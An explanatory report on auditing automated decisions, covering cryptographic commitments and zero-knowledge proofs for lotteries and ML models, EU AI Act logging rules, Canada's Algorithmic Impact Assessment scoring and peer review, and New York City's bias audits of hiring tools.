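Suppose an agency has two visas and five entrants. It announces that the seed will be the sum of two numbers from 1 to 50, one chosen secretly by the agency and the other on a ball drawn in public from a set of 50. For each entrant, it will multiply the seed by the last two digits of their passport number, divide by 101 and keep the remainder as the score. The two entrants with the lowest scores win the visas.

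Before entries open, the agency picks 27 as its number and 614 as its opening key. It joins them into 27614, squares that, divides by 50,021 and publishes the remainder, 12,872, as its commitment. When entries close, it also commits to the list of entrants, so that it cannot add or drop anyone after seeing the ball. The ball is 43. The agency then reveals 27 and 614, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it gives 12,872. The seed is 27 + 43 = 70.

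| Entrant, in order of arrival | Passport digits | 70 × digits | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 980 | 71 | |
| Bo | 62 | 4,340 | 98 | |
| Chen | 35 | 2,450 | 26 | Wins |
| Dina | 81 | 5,670 | 14 | Wins |
| Emil | 47 | 3,290 | 58 | |

The faulty program of 2011 would have picked Ana and Bo, who came first.

The agency can't publish this table, because passport numbers are private and anyone who knew Dina's score could work out her digits. Emil can calculate that his own score is 58, but he can't tell whether two people scored lower. The zero-knowledge proof shows him, without revealing Dina's digits or score, that every entrant's committed digits *d* and score *s* satisfy 70 × *d* = 101 × *q* + *s*, where *q* is a whole number and *s* lies between 0 and 100, and that the announced winners have the two lowest values of *s*.

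The squaring trick is too weak for real use. The number 22407 also leaves a remainder of 12,872, so the agency could falsely claim it had committed to 22 with the key 407. The seed would then be 65, Ana's score would be 1, and she would win. A laptop could also find the secret before the draw by trying all 50,000 combinations of number and key in a moment. Real systems use a key too long to guess and a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published two inputs with the same fingerprint.

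Commitments and proofs might not have prevented the 2011 failure. The Department could have committed to the faulty program and then correctly proved that it had run that program on every entry. Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body to check the committed source code against the law. The agency in the example proves that its result follows the announced rule, so it could not produce a valid proof if its program failed to shuffle the entries. An agency can do this only if it can write its rule as arithmetic, which is easy for a lottery.

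### Proofs about trained models

Checking the rule is harder for machine learning, where the rule is millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that software derived from data. Developers resist showing the weights to auditors because of trade secrecy and privacy concerns (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). With a cryptographic commitment and a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can keep the weights secret and still show that it used the same ones throughout.

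Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues extended this to training in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). In their system, the developer commits to its training data and final weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then propose a test, such as whether the data contain certain copyrighted works, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender and $108 for an image classifier. The developer does most of the computation, since proving a training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, while checking the proof took a hundredth of a second.

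General-purpose proof systems seemed too slow for large language models. Chen, Tang and Kang's *ZKTorch* (2025) estimated that such a system could need hundreds of hours to prove one run of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights. Specialised systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed one of them, zkLLM, at 388 seconds on that model. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it partly as a defence against routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system and gives measurements for both.

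| System | Model size | What the system proved | Proving time | Weights stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, timed by *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | One run | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, from Solberg | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens (word fragments) | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, from Solberg | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch of 24 | Yes |

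The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so their times don't show which is faster. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. Both systems also change the model by replacing its usual decimal arithmetic, whose results vary slightly between machines, with whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's main test, the whole-number version agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Because the two versions can differ, a company that wants to prove its replies has to serve customers the whole-number version.

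Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times. Few companies would pay that for every chatbot reply, but an auditor seeking proofs for a few thousand disputed decisions could afford it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits, and sampling or tamper-resistant hardware for heavy traffic.

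The most useful of these designs for auditors may be one that certifies test results. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses a measure, such as the gap in a model's errors between two groups. The auditor chooses the test data only after the developer has committed to the model's weights, so the developer can't tune the model to the data. A buyer could use this procedure to check the error rates on a vendor's model card against its own cases without seeing the model. Proving a test result for a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds, a figure calculated by adding timings for the main operations rather than timing a complete run.

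Proving how a large model was trained remains impractical. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as substantially harder than proving a single use of a model, because training is long, partly random and done on a vastly larger scale. One system cited in the survey takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image network, and training a language model takes a great many steps.

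### What Article 12 requires

Legislators have so far asked for much less. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system may have become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and help the organisation using it monitor its operation.

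The article largely lets the provider decide what the log contains, as procedural oversight usually does. It specifies the contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Other articles require providers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and let authorities demand them from the provider.

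If an organisation kept only this minimum, an auditor might not have enough records to work with. The auditor in the housing allowance example relied on a year of logged times, and half of them might be gone under a six-month rule. Article 12 also doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident, so an auditor may not notice if someone has edited it. A law could close this gap at little expense by requiring the organisation to chain its entries and send the latest fingerprint to a regulator each day. The fingerprint is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the people in the log.

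### A faithfully applied rule can still be a bad one

Proof that a rule was followed does not show that the rule is fair. A lottery that openly favoured the earliest entrants would pass every check described here. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. As a partial remedy, they suggest proving that a secret rule has some stated property, for instance that reversing an applicant's gender would not change the decision, though someone still has to decide which properties matter.

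A proof also doesn't guarantee that the inputs are true. Kroll and colleagues concede that an official could add invented entrants to the visa lottery and give their winning places to anyone, and that this is difficult to rule out. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not protect against manipulated training data. In the housing example, the agency could prove that version 2.1 of the model had scored every claim even while the model kept repeating the mistakes of past investigators.

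In reply, Kroll and colleagues argue that overseers must first know how a system decides, or at least that it follows some fixed rule. Courts often settle what a vague law means only after a dispute, and they can't do so unless the organisation can show which rule it applied. Officials who write a rule that a computer can follow must also make choices that a statute may have left open, and the public can then dispute them.

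*Smirnov v. Clinton* supports the argument for records that can be checked. The litigants spent part of the appeal on how the program had chosen its winners, which a log and a committed program would have settled quickly. But the lottery is also the easiest case for the argument. Its rule was public and simple, and entrants were entitled only to an equal chance, so following the rule was nearly all that fairness required. A rejected claimant or job applicant usually objects to the rule itself.

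The reply is weaker where the rule stays secret, as it may when a tax authority selects returns to audit. The public then learns only that the authority applied some rule consistently, and cannot debate the rule's merits until a court unseals it. The reply is also weaker for a large model, because people cannot debate whether 32 billion parameters are just. They can debate how the model behaves in tests, however, and a commitment ties the test results to the model the organisation uses. An organisation that had made a commitment could not answer a bad audit by saying that the auditor had tested a different version.

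## Canada's impact assessment questionnaire for government systems

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to consider whom a system could hurt before they use software to make or support decisions about people. They do this by completing an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers add up to a score, which places the system at one of four levels, each with its own precautions.

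The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration, and the Secretariat is the department that serves it. The directive is an internal order to departments, not an Act of Parliament. It took effect in April 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. One senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, must complete the questionnaire, publish the results and meet the directive's other requirements.

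According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 institutions must comply with the directive. It applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a permit or opening an investigation. The software need not be AI, and a human may still make the final decision, so a system that only produces a score for an officer to consult is covered. A program that only applies a clear legal threshold, such as a minimum age of 18, is not covered because it doesn't replace human judgement.

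### From answers to a level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department does to manage the risk. Each answer carries points. The scoring rule comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guidance as it stood in May 2026:

1. The points for the risk answers add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169.
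2. The points for the mitigation answers add up to the mitigation score, which can reach 77.
3. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score. If it is 80% or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.
4. The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

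Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction.

Suppose a Canadian department wants to use the fraud score from the housing allowance example. The table shows the Secretariat's maximums and invented points for the department.

| Area | Questions | Maximum | Housing fraud score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
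| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | 47 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **50** |

The project gets impact points because a wrongly stopped allowance can leave a household behind on the rent, and data points because the model uses personal information about income. Its raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, and its 50 mitigation points are only 65% of those available, too few for a deduction. This puts the project at Level III, though a few different answers would change the level.

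| Changed answers | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 50 | 95 | 56% | III |
| The department adds safeguards worth 11 points | 95 | 61 | 95 | 56% | III |
| It adds safeguards worth 12 points | 95 | 62 | 80.75 | 48% | II |
| It adds none, but cannot answer risk questions worth 12 points | 83 | 50 | 83 | 49% | II |
| It adds safeguards worth 12 points, but lets the system stop payments by itself, which adds 15 risk points | 110 | 62 | 93.5 | 55% | III |

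The first 61 mitigation points don't affect the project's score, but the 62nd reduces it by 14.25 points and moves the project down a level. The deduction lowers the level only for projects just above a boundary. A project at 56% can drop to Level II, but one at 65% stays at Level III however well the department manages its risks.

The fourth row follows from the Secretariat's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when officials don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it gives unknown risks the lowest risk score. The housing department could reach Level II because its vendor refused to explain how the model works, and the GovAI fact sheets show that vendors often disclose little. Giving unknown risks the highest score would encourage departments to find out.

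Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, to learn which requirements will apply, and again before launch, to check that the answers describe what they built. They publish the second version. In an older edition of the online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, officials could see a running score and redo the questionnaire as often as they liked. This helps with planning but also shows a team which answer would bring its project below a score threshold.

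### What each level requires

In the 2023 text of the directive, the requirements rise with the level.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is in use | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Reasons to the client with any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
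| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human makes the final decision | Human makes the final decision |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
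| Plans for a breakdown | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Gender-based Analysis Plus is the federal method for studying how a policy's effects differ by sex, age, disability, ethnicity and similar factors. The deputy head is a department's most senior civil servant. At every impact level, departments must also test for bias, monitor results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision.

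If the housing project dropped from Level III to Level II, the deputy head would no longer have to approve it and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. Only the department's own promise would then require a caseworker to read each file. Even where a human must decide, the protection may be weak. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies warned in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that people tend to regard a system's output as objective, which can distort the judgement of the person checking it.

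Systems rated Level I face very few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorts older employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation shows a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. These scores put the model at Level I, so the department didn't have to notify claimants or find an expert to review it.

In November 2024 the Government of Canada proposed stricter requirements for the lower levels. Under its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), departments would have to give notice even at Level I, staff would be able to override the system at every level, and an assistant deputy minister would have to approve Level I and II systems. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and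 better testing and monitoring among the main improvements.

### How peer review should work

From Level II upwards, experts check the department's answers before launch. The process draws on a 2020 report by Bronson and Millar, two University of Ottawa researchers. In the university's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, Millar recalls that nobody else in the world was doing this kind of review at the time.

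The Government of Canada published instructions for peer review in January 2025. Under the current version, the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department selects its own reviewers and may pay them. Reviewers can come from another public body, a university, a civil society group or a private company, or the department can use an advisory board that the Secretariat designates. A reviewer normally needs at least five years of relevant experience. Reviewers must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including payment, earlier work on the system and personal ties, and the department must resolve these before signing an agreement. The government advises departments to choose outside reviewers and to be wary of reviewing each other's systems in turn.

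The reviewer first compares the questionnaire with the department's documents. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* tells the reviewer to check whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. If the assessment needs updating, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the problem. The reviewer then examines the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself. The reviewer gets access to the model "where possible" but does not have to reproduce its results. The government suggests allowing one to three months.

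The reviewer's report separates major problems, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department replies and may reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The assistant deputy minister then considers the report and the reply. The department must publish the full report before launch. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents this, it must instead write a plain-language summary in consultation with the reviewer and publish it before launch with a justification for withholding the rest. The department doesn't have to publish its reply, although the government encourages it to.

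A reviewer who compares every answer with the documents can correct honest mistakes and make dishonest scores harder to defend. But the department picks the reviewer, supplies the evidence and may write the only version of the review that the public sees. Review is also required only from Level II. A department that wrongly scores a project at 24% avoids it, so the projects whose risks are most underestimated may go unreviewed. The Secretariat could reduce this problem by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to reviewers it chooses.

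### What departments have published

Departments were slow to comply. Early on, the public portal held only one assessment, submitted by the Treasury Board, according to a *Globe and Mail* report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. By the third review of the directive, in 2022, Bitar and colleagues counted only five. They noted that the directive applied only to systems developed or bought after April 2020, that the pandemic had taken up departments' time, and that some institutions may not have known about the rule. Some departments had published their assessments only after the system was running. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone, although the government's compliance rules allow financial penalties in severe cases.

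Redden and McKelvey later counted 18 assessments, and Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, counted 22 by August 2024. Nearly half of those 22 concerned systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada. Others came from the employment, transport and veterans departments and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. More have been published since. The Open Government Portal lists an August 2025 assessment of facial recognition for passports, with peer review among its keywords, and GC HR and Pay's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026) describes a tool that supports work on public servants' pay.

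Twenty-two is a small number for 97 institutions. Bitar and colleagues cite an official count of more than 300 federal AI projects in 2019–20. Many of those may have been experiments, predated the rule or had nothing to do with decisions about people, so the gap between 300 and 22 doesn't measure non-compliance. Outsiders can't measure it without a complete list of the systems that need an assessment.

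Redden and McKelvey wanted a public register of government systems, and the government had published a first version by November 2025. Officials compiled it partly from impact assessments and partly from access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. They needed the other sources, which suggests that the assessments covered only part of the government's AI. If the register marked every system that falls under the directive and linked to its assessment, anyone could see which systems lacked one.

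### What an immigration lawyer found

Some immigration lawyers read the published assessments closely. Kaye interviewed one of them, William Tao of British Columbia, whose clients' applications may pass through the immigration department's systems. The assessments are the main public source of information about those systems, which can affect whether a person may work in Canada or has to live apart from a spouse or children.

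The immigration department built a tool to sort work permit applications from young people in an international exchange programme, and published the tool's Gender-based Analysis Plus along with the questionnaire. This surprised Tao, who had criticised the assessment process. Lawyers had previously requested such analyses with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the system categorises applicants.

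A lawyer who knows this can ask what part a client's country of origin played in a decision, though Kaye reports no case won with this information. The revealing details came from the accompanying analysis, which the 2023 directive required departments to complete but not to publish. Requiring publication, with exceptions for security and privacy, would probably help applicants more than adding a dozen questions to the form.

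### How far the amendments answer the criticisms

The Secretariat has revised the directive three times. At first it had to review the directive every six months, which proved unworkable because the amendments from the first review took over 18 months. It now does so every two years.

Late publication was the easiest fault to correct, and since April 2023 departments have had to publish the assessment before launch. Since then they have also had to publish at least a summary of any peer review, which they could previously keep private. The public still sees an assessment only after most design decisions have been made. The AI Now Institute's 2018 scheme would have let people comment and object before an agency acquired a system, but Canada's directive has no such stage.

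The 2023 amendments also extended the directive to the government's internal services, after press reports that departments were using algorithms in recruitment. The directive now protects federal employees and job applicants as well as the public. The Secretariat applied the questionnaire to its own hiring, and the Open Government Portal lists the resulting February 2024 assessment of a staffing pilot called Knockri.

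The directive still has large exemptions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is outside the directive because of the law that created it, and so are the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are exempt, although the government encourages departments to comply where they can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them, and ordinary retraining may not count as a significant modification. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending the directive to independent bodies such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, though including them would matter less to most Canadians than including the tax agency.

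Self-scoring is harder to fix. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the questionnaire, told Kaye that the quality of assessments varies but has improved over five years. IT staff often ran the early assessments, and he doubted that technical specialists with no background in law or social effects were equipped for the task. The fourth review proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the directive. Having to sign gives the assistant deputy minister a personal reason to read the answers, but the same official runs the programme that would use the system and so has an interest in approving it.

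McKelvey argues that a questionnaire may be a limited evaluation tool and that its score is open to interpretation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has responded mainly by asking for more information. An earlier version of its questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the 2025 update added detail about systems, algorithms and impacts, with more space for explanations.

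Adding all the answers into one total lets low scores in some areas dilute a severe harm in another, and more questions don't solve this. The impact questions are worth 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible score on every impact question and no points elsewhere would reach 31%, which is Level II, and could make decisions without a human. A real system that harmful would score points in other areas too. The Secretariat could prevent the dilution by letting the most serious impact answers set a minimum level, whatever the total.

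No score prohibits a system, although Level IV systems need Treasury Board approval. The fourth review therefore proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against a person based only on an AI prediction of crime. The list would add detailed rules for cases where even a careful assessment should not be enough to justify using a system.

The amendments have done least for the people the systems affect. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67 (87%) and earn the full deduction. The government recommends including affected groups in consultations on peer review "where possible", but a department can complete the process without hearing from them. Requiring some consultation with affected people before granting the deduction would add little work and would give departments a reason to consult them.

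The questionnaire also records officials' expectations, which may prove wrong. Departments must update it on a schedule they largely choose, and when a system's functions or scope change. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission by an advocacy group, called for continuous monitoring. The fourth review's proposals included a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and every time staff overrule the system, and to act on those records. If caseworkers at the housing department overruled a third of the flags on people with irregular wages, that would be better evidence of the system's impact than any answer written before launch.

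## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City makes private employers publish figures, calculated by an outside auditor, on what their hiring software has already done, whereas Canada's questionnaire mostly records what officials expect a system to do. In 2021 the city council passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, postponed the start twice and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

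The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores job applications. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, gives three conditions for using one to assess candidates for a job or promotion in the city:

1. An independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year.
2. The employer has posted a summary of the results on its website, or a link to one, with the date it began using the tool.
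3. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer has told candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice must also explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as one for a disability. Local Law 144 itself does not give candidates a right to have a human read their application instead.

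Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, a job posting or an applicant. If it means a tool, a year of fines at the top rate would cost an employer $547,500 per tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection considers auditors independent if they don't work for the employer or the vendor, had no part in making, selling or using the tool, and have no financial interest in either company. The department doesn't keep a list of approved auditors, and the employer or vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor.

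### What the auditor calculates

If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moved forward or put in a given class. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which the rule defines as the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample (quoted in Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate.

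In an invented example, a tool screens 800 applicants from two groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| B | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.75 |

American employment lawyers compare such ratios with the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines on employee selection. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Group B's ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 threshold. To reach it, the tool would have had to select six more of the group's members, 96 instead of 90.

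The rule is only a rough guide. An employer may still lose a discrimination case with a ratio above the threshold, and may be able to justify a method that falls below it.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) describes the law's calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines, but the city adopted only the formula and set no minimum ratio. Employers must publish the ratio whatever it is, but Local Law 144 lets them keep using the tool even if the ratio is 0.20. General laws against discrimination still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, not DCWP, enforces the city's own. Illinois covers both disclosure and discrimination in its Human Rights Act, through amendments that since January 2026 have required employers to give notice of AI and prohibited its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

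The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories in federal employment reports yield up to 23 ratios. The law doesn't require ratios for age, disability or pregnancy.

The scoring rate also has a weakness, because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose a second tool scores the same 800 applicants and the employer interviews the top 80.

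| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 300 | |
| Scored above the median | 260 (52%) | 140 (47%) | 0.90 |
| Reached an interview | 65 (13%) | 15 (5%) | 0.38 |

The employer has to publish only the 0.90, although applicants from group A were 2.6 times as likely to get an interview. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors measure gaps along the whole range of scores. Even one extra row for the employer's actual cut-off would have revealed the gap in interview rates.

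### Employers decide whether the law covers them

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DCWP's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds.

Suppose two banks rent the same program for scoring résumés, and applicants can't see how either bank weights its hiring criteria. The first bank gives the score 40% of the weight, and gives 30% each to experience and a recruiter's opinion. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. The second gives the score and the recruiter's opinion 50% each. It needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh the recruiter's opinion, even though the bank relies on the score more heavily than the first bank does.

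*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) traces how the definition became so narrow. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments that DCWP received in its last round of consultation. Between July and December 2023 they also interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, most of whom audited hiring tools or prepared companies for an audit. Civil society groups often asked the city to delete the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted the words kept, and the city kept them. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted also described lobbying by AI vendors and large employers. The definition of machine learning is narrow too. According to Groves and colleagues, it excludes programs whose weights a person has set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

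Wright and colleagues measured how many employers had posted anything. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so most of the jobs were professional. They checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct any errors.

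| Employers | Number | With an audit | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The table can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool isn't covered. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be keeping it private, or have posted it somewhere the students didn't look. An employer without a posted notice may have emailed it to applicants, which the law allows. Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Even after counting the employers that comply,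 researchers don't know how many have to.

The employers' replies are consistent with this. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report estimated that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software may not score applicants, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so the gap between 2% and 98% doesn't measure violations either.

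Wright and colleagues would require an audit of any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claimed to give the result. Employers would have to pay for audits of scores that barely affect their decisions, and could no longer escape the duty by relying on the software less. But an inspector would only need to know which software an employer used, not how its recruiters made decisions. Alternatively, the city could keep its definition and require every employer with a scoring tool to state publicly whether it considers the tool covered, and why. DCWP could then investigate a doubtful answer, which it can't do when an employer posts nothing.

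### What the published audits show

The two collections of audits seem at first to show different amounts of bias. Wright and colleagues removed duplicates from the 18 audits that the Cornell students found, which left 13 reports. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues counted each tool and type of job separately, which gave 116 audits in their 44 reports. In 53% of those audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

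Much of the difference comes from whether ratios or audits are counted. If nine in every 386 ratios were low and the low ones were scattered at random, an audit with all 23 ratios would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Gerchick and colleagues also had more audits, from a longer period. All the low ratios they found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of these sets of results, the group with the low rate was non-White and the comparison group was White.

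Published audits are probably more favourable than unpublished ones. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some also believed that many, if not most, tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

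An employer has a reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit, which might cost far more than a city fine that the employer will probably never pay. A legislature could remove this motive by barring the use of published audits in court, but that would take evidence away from the people the law is meant to protect. Temporary protection might be better, such as six months in which an employer that has published a low ratio can correct or drop the tool.

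### Missing, pooled and invented data

Even an honest auditor may not be able to calculate the true ratio, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for a large majority. Auditors have to report how many applicants they left out, but not how the tool treated those applicants.

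The effect can be large. Suppose that, in the first example, another 100 applicants had left the question about their group blank. The published impact ratio for group B would still be 0.75. But if all 100 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, B's actual selection rate would be 90 out of 400, or 22.5%, and its impact ratio would be 0.56. If the tool selected them all, B's rate would be 190 out of 400, or 47.5%. That is 1.19 times group A's rate, so A would be the disadvantaged group.

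Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits that disclosed enough information. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to a single group, which is a deliberately extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that these applicants were distributed like the rest, the share fell to 28%.

An auditor can narrow the range with almost no extra work by publishing the selection rate of the applicants whose group is unknown. If the tool selected 30 of the 100 in the example, and group A's rate is held at 40%, B's ratio must lie between 0.61 and 0.91. The ratio is 0.61 if all 70 rejected applicants belonged to B and none of the 30 selected ones did, and 0.91 if the reverse is true. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this calculation.

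A second problem is that an employer can publish an audit based largely on other companies' applicants. DCWP allows auditors to pool data from several users of a tool, and an employer may rely on the result if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too little data for a meaningful audit of their own, but it can also hide a bad result at an individual company.

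| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 440 of 1,100 | 420 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

The small employer may post the 0.95 figure. Readers of real audits often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed identical figures in reports from different companies. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably include results from the same analyses. This may be legal, but four such reports can contain much less evidence than they seem to. Requiring each employer to publish its own figures beside the pooled ones would solve most of the problem.

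DCWP lets auditors use test data when they have too little historical data, but it has set no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one audit, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, so the audit would show little bias regardless of how the real tool behaved.

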